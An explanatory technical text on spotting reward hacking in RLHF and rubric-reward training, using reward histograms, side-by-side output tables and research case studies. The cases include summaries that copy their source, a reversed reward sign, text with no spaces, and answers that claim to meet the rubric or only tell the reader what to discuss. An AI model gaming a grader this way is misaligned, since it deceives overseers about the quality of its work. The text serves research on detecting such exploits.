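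There is also a mathematical reason to look at differences. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only gaps between scores, adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves every predicted preference the same, so preference data cannot determine c(x). A pooled histogram mixes these arbitrary offsets with real variation in quality, whereas subtracting one output's reward from another's for the same prompt removes them. (The good match between rewards and human ratings for *Llama 2* suggests that the offsets were not severe there.)

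Reward differences between models are noisy when each model supplies only one output per prompt, because both outputs are sampled randomly. Averaging the rewards of several outputs per prompt before subtracting reduces this noise. As a control, one can also run the same checkpoint on all the prompts twice and plot the differences between the two sets of rewards in a separate histogram. Its width shows how much rewards differ by chance alone.

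### Marks left by processing

Training software usually alters the rewards before the algorithm uses them, and a log may contain the altered values. The KL penalty distorts a histogram the most. The formula for the optimal model π* implies that every output to a given prompt has the same penalised reward, β·log Z(x), whether it is an excellent answer or an exploit. In the earlier example with an exploit worth 6, the raw rewards at λ = 1.5 form a bell around 1.5 and a tall spike at 6, but the penalised reward of every output is 1.61. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the penalised rewards will still differ somewhat, but a plot of them still tends to hide the second peak.

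Another common step is whitening, which subtracts the mean of the rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If the software whitens each batch separately, every batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the histogram cannot move to the right even if the model improves. Huang and colleagues describe a variant that adds the mean back afterwards, which lets the histogram move but not become wider or narrower. Whitening also affects what the model learns, and Huang and colleagues' models wrote shorter summaries when trained with it.

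Some reward models give scores between 0 and 1, and the choice of scale then changes the shape of the histogram. *Llama 2* converts such scores with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), before whitening. A score of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and one of 0.999 becomes 6.9, so two scores that are indistinguishable on the original scale end up more than two points apart. The conversion keeps the outputs in the same order, but it can make a long upper tail appear or disappear.

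Their reward also combined scores from two models. For prompts tagged as risky, and for any output with a safety score below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. For example, if an output to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16, its reward is 0.9. If the safety score is 0.14 instead, the reward is 0.14. After the logit transform, that is a drop from 2.2 to −1.8. A histogram of the combined reward can have two peaks because of this switch alone. Plotting the two scores separately avoids the problem.

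Fixed penalties produce the most recognisable feature in a reward histogram, a spike at one exact value. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. They had scaled the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the penalty was one standard deviation below the starting model's average. If those rewards were normally distributed, the reward model would have scored 16% of the starting model's outputs below −1, so leaving those outputs unfinished would have raised their reward.

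Huang and colleagues used the same value for summaries without an end-of-text marker. Their reward model had learned to score a summary only at that marker, so an unfinished summary has no valid score. But they had chosen a different zero, namely the average reward of the human-written reference summaries. On one sample post, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters gave these scores:

| Source of the summary | Reward |
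|---|---|
| Base model | −6.72 |
| Supervised model | −3.42 |
| Human reference | −1.66 |
| Model tuned with PPO | 2.87 |

On that scale, a reward of −1 for an unfinished summary is higher than the rewards for the finished summaries by the supervised model and the human. The same −1 was a clear penalty for a typical output in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, but could be a bonus in Huang and colleagues'. A reward of 1 also means different things. It is one standard deviation above the starting model's average in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, and one point above the average human summary in Huang and colleagues'.

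The simplest way to handle unfinished outputs is to leave them out of the histogram and report their share separately. A drop in that share can account for much of a gain in average reward. For example, suppose unfinished outputs score −1 and their share falls from 20% to 2%. If finished outputs average 0.5 throughout, the overall average still rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

### Pass-or-fail checks and rubrics

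When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a histogram of single rewards has two bars and contains no more information than the average. A histogram of each prompt's pass rate over several outputs is more useful. Suppose a model attempts each prompt eight times and passes half of all its attempts. If every prompt has a 50% chance of success, about 27% of prompts will have exactly four passes, and fewer than 1% will have none or all eight. If the model instead always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, every prompt will have none or eight. The average is 50% in both cases, but the histogram shows whether the model is unreliable everywhere or lacks particular skills.

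Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If all eight fail, the true pass rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. If a prompt goes from zero passes to one or two after training, its true pass rate may not have changed. If it goes from zero to eight, the rate has almost certainly changed, and the outputs are worth reading to see whether the model learned to solve the problem or to satisfy a faulty test.

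Rubric rewards fall between these cases, because a short rubric allows only a few totals. With the weights 5, 3 and −2 from the riddle's rubric, the possible rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and the gaps between them come from the weights, not the model. Different outputs can also get the same reward. An answer that names the sponge but fails the other two criteria gets 0.5, and so does one that never names the sponge but meets the other two. A bar chart of how often outputs meet each criterion, before and after training, distinguishes these two kinds of answer.

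### Histograms of other quantities

Since an exploit and an excellent answer can have the same reward, some researchers have looked for a different quantity in which they come apart. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that first compresses each prompt and output into a list of numbers, the latent vector, and computes the reward from that. Its training favours vectors that predict human preferences and contain little else about the text. The researchers took the vectors of the supervised model's outputs, computed their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far each RL-tuned output's vector s lies from them by the Mahalanobis distance:

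D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

For a single number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The distance for a vector also accounts for correlations between its components, so an unusual combination of individually ordinary values counts as far away.

They tuned four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 15 datasets. In the histograms of D, the outputs they had labelled as exploits formed a separate group at large distances, while the other RL-tuned outputs overlapped with the supervised model's. To get a single figure for each checkpoint, they calculated the share of outputs so distant that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. This share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in the runs with a standard reward model.

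The method is limited as a general tool because it requires training a special reward model. The pattern appeared in InfoRM's latent vectors but not in those of a standard reward model, where outliers were scattered and did not reliably indicate exploits. The 1% threshold also relies on the supervised vectors being close to normally distributed, which the researchers arranged by discarding the more extreme ones. Because the distance measures unfamiliarity, the method might also flag a model that learned to write much better answers than the supervised model, though this did not seem to happen much in their runs.

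In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured energy loss inside the tuned model. At each token, a layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. They call the sum of the absolute values in a list its energy, and define a layer's energy loss as the energy going in minus the energy coming out, averaged over the tokens of the output. For a single token, an input of (3, −2) and an output of (1, −1) would give a loss of 5 − 2 = 3. The energy loss in the final layer grew during training. In histograms for several open models, it was larger for outputs from RL-tuned models than for outputs from supervised ones, and largest for outputs labelled as exploits.

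They also proved that as energy loss grows, an upper limit on how much information the output carries about the prompt falls, but only up to a certain loss, after which the limit rises again. The falling limit would fit exploits that ignore the question. When they subtracted a penalty for changes in energy loss from the reward, the labelled exploits largely disappeared and GPT-4 preferred the resulting outputs. A developer who trains against a quantity in this way can no longer use it as an independent warning, and the proxy reward is a poor warning for the same reason.

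How much all these histograms prove depends on who decided which outputs were exploits. For dialogue, GPT-4 decided. Its instructions in the energy-loss experiments listed three patterns: large amounts of irrelevant material, needless refusals and heavy repetition. For summaries, Miao and colleagues considered the exploits too hard to describe to GPT-4, so they used InfoRM's outliers as the labels. The energy-loss histograms for summaries therefore show that two automatic detectors from overlapping research teams agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers.

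To check the labels, the researchers had two expert annotators read 200 outputs for each task. The annotators' verdicts matched GPT-4's in 97.5% of the dialogue cases and InfoRM's in 95% of the summaries. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 outputs were exploits. If only 5% were, a labeller that marked every output as normal would also reach 95%. The annotators also worked from the researchers' descriptions of what counts as an exploit, so an exploit of a kind that nobody had described would have stayed among the normal outputs in all of these plots.

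## Side-by-side tables of outputs from base, supervised and RL-tuned models

Finding an exploit that nobody has described yet requires reading outputs, and it helps to compare them with an earlier checkpoint's outputs to the same prompts. Published comparisons like this go back at least to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. They called it "perilous" to rely only on raters from the firm that had also supplied the training labels.

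### Random continuations, with and without a KL penalty

One table covers the task of continuing a book excerpt in a positive, happy way. It shows three excerpts drawn at random from a test set, each with three random continuations from each of three models: the starting model, a model tuned on a sentiment classifier's score, and a model tuned on a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model continues with plain dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer. In all three continuations from the model tuned on human comparisons, the policeman smiles.

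The same habit appears in the other rows. Some form of the word "smile" occurs in seven of the nine continuations from the model tuned on human comparisons, two of the nine from the classifier-tuned model, and none from the starting model. In a separate test on 1,024 excerpts, raters preferred the model tuned on human comparisons to the starting model 88% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model relies on one device. It is unclear whether the smiles are an exploit, since raters were instructed to consider the characters' moods, but a developer who wanted varied cheerful fiction would want to know about them.

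Another table shows outputs from a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained on the sentiment classifier without a KL penalty. It has two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A variant with an entropy bonus (extra reward for varied outputs) produced strings that differed slightly but all contained "Love this ride instantly". Both models' rewards averaged about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. A histogram of these rewards would suggest that training had succeeded. Readers can spot the gibberish in a single continuation, but they have to compare several to see that the model ignores the excerpt.

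Readers won't always agree on which output is best. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four outputs, they made the same choice about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Printed samples are more reliable for catching failures than for judging small differences in quality.

### One Reddit post and five summaries

Huang and colleagues printed tables that cover more models. One table is for a Reddit post whose rewards appeared earlier, as an example of how the zero of the scale matters. The post's author has been with his girlfriend for five years and has fallen for a friend. His girlfriend made him tell her, they are spending a week apart, and he wants the feelings to go away. The table also has a summary from a model tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. All the models that wrote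 summaries have 1 billion parameters.

The base model's output repeats the post's title as a question and answers it with unfinished advice, which says both that the poster isn't in a relationship and that he is in one with the wrong person. The supervised model produces one sentence about having feelings for a friend and omits the girlfriend, who is essential to the dilemma. The RL-tuned model's summary mentions the five years and the new feelings, adds that they are "driving me crazy", and ends with "Completely lost". The DPO model's summary consists mostly of lightly edited sentences from the post. The human summary is a terse list of four points.

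| Summary by | Reward | Long relationship | Feelings for someone else | He has told her | Wants the feelings to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −6.72 | no | no | no | no |
| Supervised model | −3.42 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Human | −1.66 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO model | 1.35 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RL-tuned model | 2.87 | yes | yes | no | implied |

The base model did worst and the RL-tuned model improved on the supervised one, judging by both the rewards and the texts. But the human summary ranks only third by reward, even though it is the only one with all four points. Its reward is 4.5 lower than that of the RL-tuned summary, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that people should prefer the RL-tuned one 99% of the time. Some readers would prefer it because it is easier to read, but 99% seems unlikely.

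Length may explain part of the gap. The RL-tuned summary has 31 words and the human one 19. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare their RL-tuned models' summaries with human ones, and found that the models' win rate rose with the length of their summaries. They could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length. But the RL-tuned models also beat the supervised ones at similar summary lengths, so length does not account for the whole improvement.

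A second post shows a clearer mismatch between reward and accuracy. Its author woke to his mother's loud television and took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat until she shut off the internet. The human summary is correct and has a reward of 1.34. The RL-tuned model's summary says the mother made the racket that shook the walls and omits the revenge, yet its reward is 1.33. The rewards are nearly equal, so only someone who has read the post can tell which summary is false. The RL-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters summarized the post correctly and scored 2.47, so the method does not always produce this error.

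### Colouring tokens by their rank under the base model

Huang and colleagues also coloured every token in these summaries, using a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). At each position in the tuned model's output, the base model receives the prompt and the output so far, and ranks every possible next token by probability. The tuned model's token is unshifted (blue) if it ranks first, marginal (yellow) if it ranks second or third, and shifted (red) if it ranks lower.

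Most tokens in the summaries were blue. The tuned models differed from the base model mainly in how they began and in adding the end-of-text marker, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the ability to summarise comes mostly from pretraining. That conclusion needs some care, because the base model ranks each token based on the tuned model's preceding text. A single red token near the start can lead to a summary that the base model would seldom produce, even though every later token may be blue. If an output contains three red tokens, each with a base-model probability of 1%, the base model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of generating it.

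Newer papers have applied the same method to mathematics and reasoning. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt, left 95.1% unshifted and shifted only 0.2%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the change in the whole probability distribution at each position instead of ranks. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks left most positions nearly unchanged, often more than 80% and in some cases more than 98%. This happened even without a KL penalty, and although the tuned models performed much better.

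Colouring shows the reader the few places where tuning changed the text. But to isolate the effect of the reward, the ranks should come from the supervised model, because ranks under the base model reflect both supervised tuning and RL.

### What each column isolates

If the supervised model was made by training the base model on example answers, any systematic difference between their columns comes from those examples. If reinforcement learning then started from that supervised checkpoint, any systematic difference between the supervised and RL-tuned columns comes from training on the reward. Neither inference is justified if the supervised column comes from a different checkpoint or another company's model.

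Additional columns can separate other causes of differences in outputs. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment table compares two models with the same starting point and algorithm but different rewards. The model tuned on a classifier of Amazon reviews wrote lines such as "I love this whole room", which would suit a product review, while the one tuned on human comparisons described smiles. Their summarisation tables include reinforcement learning from both the pretrained and the supervised model, which shows whether copying whole sentences depends on the starting point.

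Across four posts in Huang and colleagues' tables, three summaries by the 1-billion-parameter RL-tuned model contain a question, such as whether to end a relationship. Three by the DPO model and one by the supervised model also contain a question, but none of the human summaries do. Both tuned models learned from the same human comparisons, so a habit they share probably comes from those comparisons and not from a quirk of one reward model. Four posts are far too few to establish this, and the habit may be harmless, because the three posts whose summaries contain questions do ask for advice. Counting question marks in a few thousand summaries would be an easy test.

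If a habit is just as common in the supervised model as in the RL-tuned one, it probably came from the example answers, or from the pretraining text if the base model has it too, and changing the reward model would not address the cause. If the habit becomes much more common during reinforcement learning, the reward probably favours it. A habit that seems new was usually present but rare before, since reinforcement learning reweights outputs that the starting model can already produce. An empty cell in the supervised column is therefore weak evidence that the supervised model never shows the habit, and how often the habit appears in each column matters more than whether it appears at all.

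The debate over the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows why these tables should include outputs from before reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this reasoning model in early 2025 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. During training, its outputs began to contain far more phrases such as "wait", followed by a correction, and many readers thought the reward had created a new ability. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model already produced "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases when given 500 mathematics questions. The phrases were more common after reinforcement learning, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

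*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" further back, through a base model's pretraining and the mid-training that follows it (further training on selected text before any tuning). It notes that some recent papers still credit reinforcement learning with discovering such phrases, without reporting how often the base model used them.

Repetition in stories is a similar case. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.51 for an untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 13.58 after training with rubric rewards. Most of the repetition was there before training, so readers need the first score to avoid attributing all of it to the rubric rewards.

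### Designing the table

As with histograms, every model needs the same prompts and generation settings. Hugging Face's film-review script, for example, drew a random output length for each prompt and used it for both models. The prompt format can still disadvantage the base model, because chat prompts contain special markers that it may never have seen. Huang and colleagues' prompts ended in "TL;DR:", the usual label for a summary on Reddit, so even the base model had a cue to summarize. If the prompts are in chat format, a second base column with outputs from plain-text versions of the prompts is worth adding.

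Each cell should hold several outputs. On the post about the friend, the DPO model with 1 billion parameters scored 1.35, while the one with 2.8 billion scored −2.97 because it failed to stop and began its summary again. With only one output per cell, readers can't tell whether the larger model often does this.

Some rows should be random, so that readers see what is typical, and others should come from sorting by reward, so that they see where the reward model was most generous. The rewards for Huang and colleagues' four posts at 1 billion parameters show that the choice of sorting rule matters:

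| Post | Supervised | RL-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings for a friend | −3.42 | 2.87 | 6.29 |
| Revenge for the television | −3.99 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Girlfriend kissed two men | 1.67 | 3.73 | 2.06 |
| Sore knees after pregnancy | 0.24 | 4.82 | 4.58 |

The false account of the revenge ranks last when rows are sorted by the RL-tuned model's reward, but second when they are sorted by the gain in reward over the supervised model. Sorting by gain also removes the arbitrary reward offset between prompts that preference data leave undetermined. The table should label random and sorted rows separately, because an exploit's frequency among the sorted rows doesn't measure how common it is overall.

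The cells should contain the full text, because showing only the first line of each output would have hidden the DPO model's false restart. Cleaning up the text can also remove evidence. *Rubric Curriculum RL* prints lines from a story in which a string of stray characters interrupts a sentence about a small-town reporter, and attributes such insertions to reward hacking. A script that strips unusual characters would have deleted the string.

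Raters should see the outputs without model names or rewards, which can be restored once the ratings are complete. Ziegler and colleagues showed their raters the outputs in random order, and Huang and colleagues did the same for their GPT judge, which might otherwise favour whichever summary came first.

### The objection that tables are cherry-picked

A table of outputs can mislead because whoever makes it can choose the model's best or worst outputs. This worry has some basis, since *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) found that papers on text generation tend to report too few of their systems' errors.

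One genuine output is enough to prove that an exploit exists, however the researcher found it, but not that the exploit is common. A page of good outputs does not show that it is absent either. To judge either of those claims, readers need to know how the outputs were selected.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) gives a strict example of such a rule. The researchers saved a fixed set of 1,024 outputs per system, drew the printed ones uniformly at random without looking at them first, and left stray symbols and special markers in place. The samples support the paper's main point, that crude procedures generating word lists or endless loops match or beat trained models on a standard automatic score, even though anyone who reads a few lines can see that their text is worse.

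A random draw can still mislead if the researcher repeats it until the result looks good. If an exploit occurs in 20% of outputs, a random table of ten outputs has an 11% chance of containing none, but someone who draws ten such tables has a 68% chance of getting at least one without the exploit. Fixing the random seed before generating any outputs prevents this. Hand-picked prompts can also mislead, because the outputs can be random while the prompts avoid every difficult topic. Ziegler and colleagues chose the examples in their main text from longer appendix tables with random excerpts, so readers can compare the chosen rows with the rest. Huang and colleagues released their models and the code for the coloured tables, so a sceptic can choose new posts and make another table.

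### Tables logged during training

Training software can save outputs during a run, as the film-review script did by saving a table at every step. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, which documents a run on the same task, recommends these tables for debugging text generation and for following the model's progress by reading its outputs.

Such a log is not yet a side-by-side table, because each step has new prompts and only the current checkpoint's outputs. The outputs at step 10 and step 70, for example, answer different prompts. Researchers can fix this by setting aside a small group of prompts and generating outputs for them at regular intervals. Each row then shows one prompt's outputs over time, so readers can see roughly when a new behavior began and whether the reward jumped at the same point.

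### Tools for comparing many outputs

*NeMo-Inspector* (2025) displays outputs from different models or settings side by side, highlights the differences and lets the user label them. It also renders formatting and equations, which makes long answers easier to read but can hide the raw characters. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) describes LLM Comparator as a tool for viewing many responses from two models side by side. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a browser tool for slower reading, which places two outputs next to each other and can mark word-level differences or token probabilities. It can also generate several outputs for the same prompt so the user can see which differences persist.

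Other tools search for the differences automatically. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicts better than another, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare whole outputs. They collect two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and have a language model list the differences within each pair. A program clusters similar differences, and a language model turns each cluster into a claim such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then tests each claim on 500 new pairs, recording how often the behaviour appears in either output and, when it does, how often the claim is right about which model shows it.

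A claim about how two models differ needs two figures, one for how often it applies and one for how often it then identifies the right model. One of Kempf and colleagues' test models was trained on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 new pairs (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all of them. Using the same method, they also found that this model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. They found that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of outputs.

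The comparison missed the main change in another test model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated that assumption in its responses to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it a reason to, so neither a person nor a program could have found the change by comparing those outputs. Kempf and colleagues also warn that judge models can be wrong and that people should check any important claim by hand.

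Automation is hardest to avoid when outputs are very long. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed 900 games, each about 50,000 tokens long, from a model being trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. In one of their methods, language models summarised the games, then the batches of games, and finally proposed how play had changed during training. Diplomacy experts rated many of the 14 resulting claims highly. But only three of the claims significantly helped judge models guess which of two short samples came from later in training.

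## Exploits found by reading outputs in research training runs

In the four training runs below, which date from 2019 to 2026, the scores looked good or merely odd, and researchers found an exploit or a mistake by reading the outputs. For each run, it matters whether another metric would also have exposed the problem, because checking a metric takes much less time than reading outputs.

### Summaries copied from the source (2019)

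Ziegler and colleagues tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using a reward model trained on 60,000 human labels. Raters preferred the RL-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Taken at face value, this result meant that a small model had become far better at summarising than people, and the researchers called it worrisome.

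One randomly chosen Reddit post opens with a remark that the text was meant as a YouTube comment, then describes a musician's love of another artist's songs. The RL-tuned model's summary skips the remark and copies the next four sentences, omitting one word. The human summary of the same post reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so a rater who chose the copied sentences had good reason to.

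Ziegler and colleagues measured copying by comparing the summaries with their sources. The RL-tuned model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The figures were 6% and 30% when reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the base model. The RL-tuned model's news summaries began with the article's first three words in 77.6% of cases, but in only 1.4% of cases when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:", so the model was not simply copying the top of the text. Reinforcement learning may not have caused this, since the base model skipped such labels too.

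The researchers also checked 30 summaries per dataset by hand for statements that the source doesn't support. The table shows their results beside the raters' preferences. Each preference figure is based on 1,024 texts, with three raters per text.

| Summaries by | RL-tuned model preferred, Reddit | RL-tuned model preferred, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
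| Supervised model | 97% | 80% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then RL | 80% | 74% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RL-tuned model | – | – | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Humans | 96% | 84% | – | – |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% | – | – |

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. They instructed raters to penalize information that was not in the source but did not mention copying. The base model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the habit. On this account, the raters got summaries that fit the instructions, and the gain was real. The models that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or merging sentences.

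The other explanation is that raters used copying as a shortcut, because checking that a sentence appears in the source takes less time and thought than checking a paraphrase. Accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied text even to human summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues favour the shortcut explanation for that preference. On Reddit, weak references like the one above may account for part of it. But the news references they printed are competent, and raters still chose the first three sentences of the article over the reference 89% of the time. Both explanations may be partly right, but copying is an exploit only to the extent that raters used it as a shortcut.

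Copying a text's first three sentences requires no training, yet raters preferred the result to the RL-tuned model's summaries by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. With 1,024 texts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison showed that the raters' preferences were a poor measure of skill at summarising, though it did not show what the model was doing. Raters preferred the RL-tuned model to the supervised one, but it scored lower on both datasets under ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human summaries. ROUGE is hardly a better measure, since on news the first three sentences scored higher than the supervised model.

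### A reversed sign (2019)

The same paper describes a run that went wrong because of a programming error. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore still held the model close to natural language, and training in effect maximised

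−r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

By the tilting formula, the optimum is the starting model's distribution multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled, which means fluent text with the lowest rewards.

The paper prints no reward curve for this run. A log of the quantity being maximised would have gone up, as in a healthy run, and there is no reason to expect that the KL divergence would have looked unusual. The problem was unmistakable only in the outputs. The raters' instructions for the task of writing happy continuations said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so under the reversed sign it received the highest reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Every output had this fault, so reading one would have been enough to reveal it. But the researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem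 only after the run had finished.

A second number, the current model's share of wins against the starting model, could also have exposed this error. In their runs with continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues regularly asked raters to choose among two outputs from each model, and the current model's share should have collapsed. The ordinary training labels would not have revealed the problem, because raters choose the best of four outputs from the same model and still pick one when all four are explicit.

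Either kind of warning helps only if somebody is watching. Raters were presumably reading these outputs during the night, but they had no way to halt the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

### Words without spaces (2024)

Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs went wrong, with high penalised rewards but a low win rate against human summaries. The GPT judge's prompt listed accuracy, coverage and coherence as criteria, so the low win rate could have come from false statements, missing facts or bad writing.

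The researchers read the outputs and found words run together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The rest of that summary has the same fault, though a patient reader can still tell that the writer feels hurt and wants advice. A developer who had only the judge's win rate would have known that something was wrong, but might have spent days looking for invented facts.

Huang and colleagues do not explain why the reward model scored such text highly. It was likely due in part to the reward model being weak. Their 1-billion-parameter reward models picked the summary that people preferred in only 62.8% of validation pairs, and in just 50.8% for one batch of labels, about the same as guessing. Text without spaces was probably also rare in the training summaries, so its scores would be little more than extrapolation.

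They published no count of the affected summaries, but counting them would be easy. In ordinary English prose, roughly one character in six is a space. A program could compute that share for every output of the run and show when the spaces began to disappear. Restoring the spaces and scoring both versions with the same reward model would show how much reward the missing spaces added.

The KL divergences of about 50 and 85 were a warning, and Huang and colleagues remark that they seem high. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the tuned model gave each token, on a geometric average, at least 2.6 times the supervised model's probability in one run and 5 times in the other. A high divergence is a reason to read the outputs, but it does not by itself show that something is wrong, because a model that has learned something useful also moves away from its starting point.

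### Answers that claimed to meet the rubric (2026)

More recently, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also measured how much reward an exploit had earned. Their paper, *OPD Before RL*, compares two ways of preparing a small Qwen2.5 model for reinforcement learning with rubric rewards. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the supervised route, the teacher wrote complete answers and the small model trained on them. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning followed in both cases, with Qwen3-32B as a judge that returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion.

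Both runs looked successful after 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, with an average reward of 0.830 for the supervised route and 0.894 for the distillation route.

One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula in statistical physics, for particles that must keep a minimum distance from each other. The excerpt from the supervised route's answer describes a derivation without giving one. It says the answer is at least 7,000 words long and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks (1.000). The distillation route's answer wrote out the sum over permitted configurations and the resulting probabilities, and scored 0.648.

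Wang and colleagues then searched the outputs for keywords and phrases that referred to the rubric or asserted the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 outputs from the supervised route (75.2%) and 1.7% of those from the distillation route.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged outputs under new instructions. Claims of correctness or compliance no longer earned credit by themselves, and the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or was a request for an answer rather than an answer. Unflagged outputs kept their original scores.

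| Supervised route, step 600 | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading by the judge | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the changed instructions, so the same judge could detect the exploit once someone had described it. The flagged outputs lost 0.57 points each on average. The distillation route's average fell from 0.894 to 0.889. This result adds little to the phrase search, because with 1.7% of outputs flagged, the average could not have fallen by more than 0.017 whatever scores the judge gave. A fairer comparison would regrade a random sample from both routes under the stricter instructions.

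Wang and colleagues did something close to that for their main results, where GPT-4o-mini graded every held-out answer under strict instructions. The supervised method scored 0.682 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 with the 7-billion one, while distillation scored 0.735 and 0.829. Distillation still leads, but by much less than in the comparison that gave 0.889 to 0.404. The two comparisons differ in judge and prompts, and perhaps in checkpoint, so the large gap doesn't show how much the methods differ in general. GPT-4o-mini may also be lenient. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested it with ordinary instructions, 19.8% of its verdicts on science criteria gave credit that a majority of three stronger judges refused.

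The exploit also removed much of the training signal. The algorithm learns from differences between eight outputs to the same prompt. At step 600, all eight received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, where the rubric reward therefore gave a real derivation no advantage over a claim to have written one. In a histogram, these outputs would form a spike at the maximum score.

The claims of compliance may have come from the teacher, which was told to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suggest that its answers included some of these claims alongside real content, and that the small model copied the claims and the judge rewarded them. When they asked the teacher only to write a complete answer, a different exploit developed. Asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, the tuned model produced an outline that told the reader to "Provide a quantitative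 example" and to discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. A rule that looked for at least five bullet points beginning with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide" flagged 42.6% of outputs at step 896, and regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A search for claims of compliance could easily have missed these outlines.

### Numbers that can warn of an unnamed exploit

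Grading the same outputs with a second judge can signal a possible exploit before anyone has described it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the current model's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. Among other measures, the paper tracks the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects.

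Mahmoud and colleagues also used a narrower measure, the share of credit gained since the previous checkpoint that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The researchers also tested a measure that requires no second judge. The current model writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view, and they compute how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In the runs with a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' reward, while the training reward was still rising.

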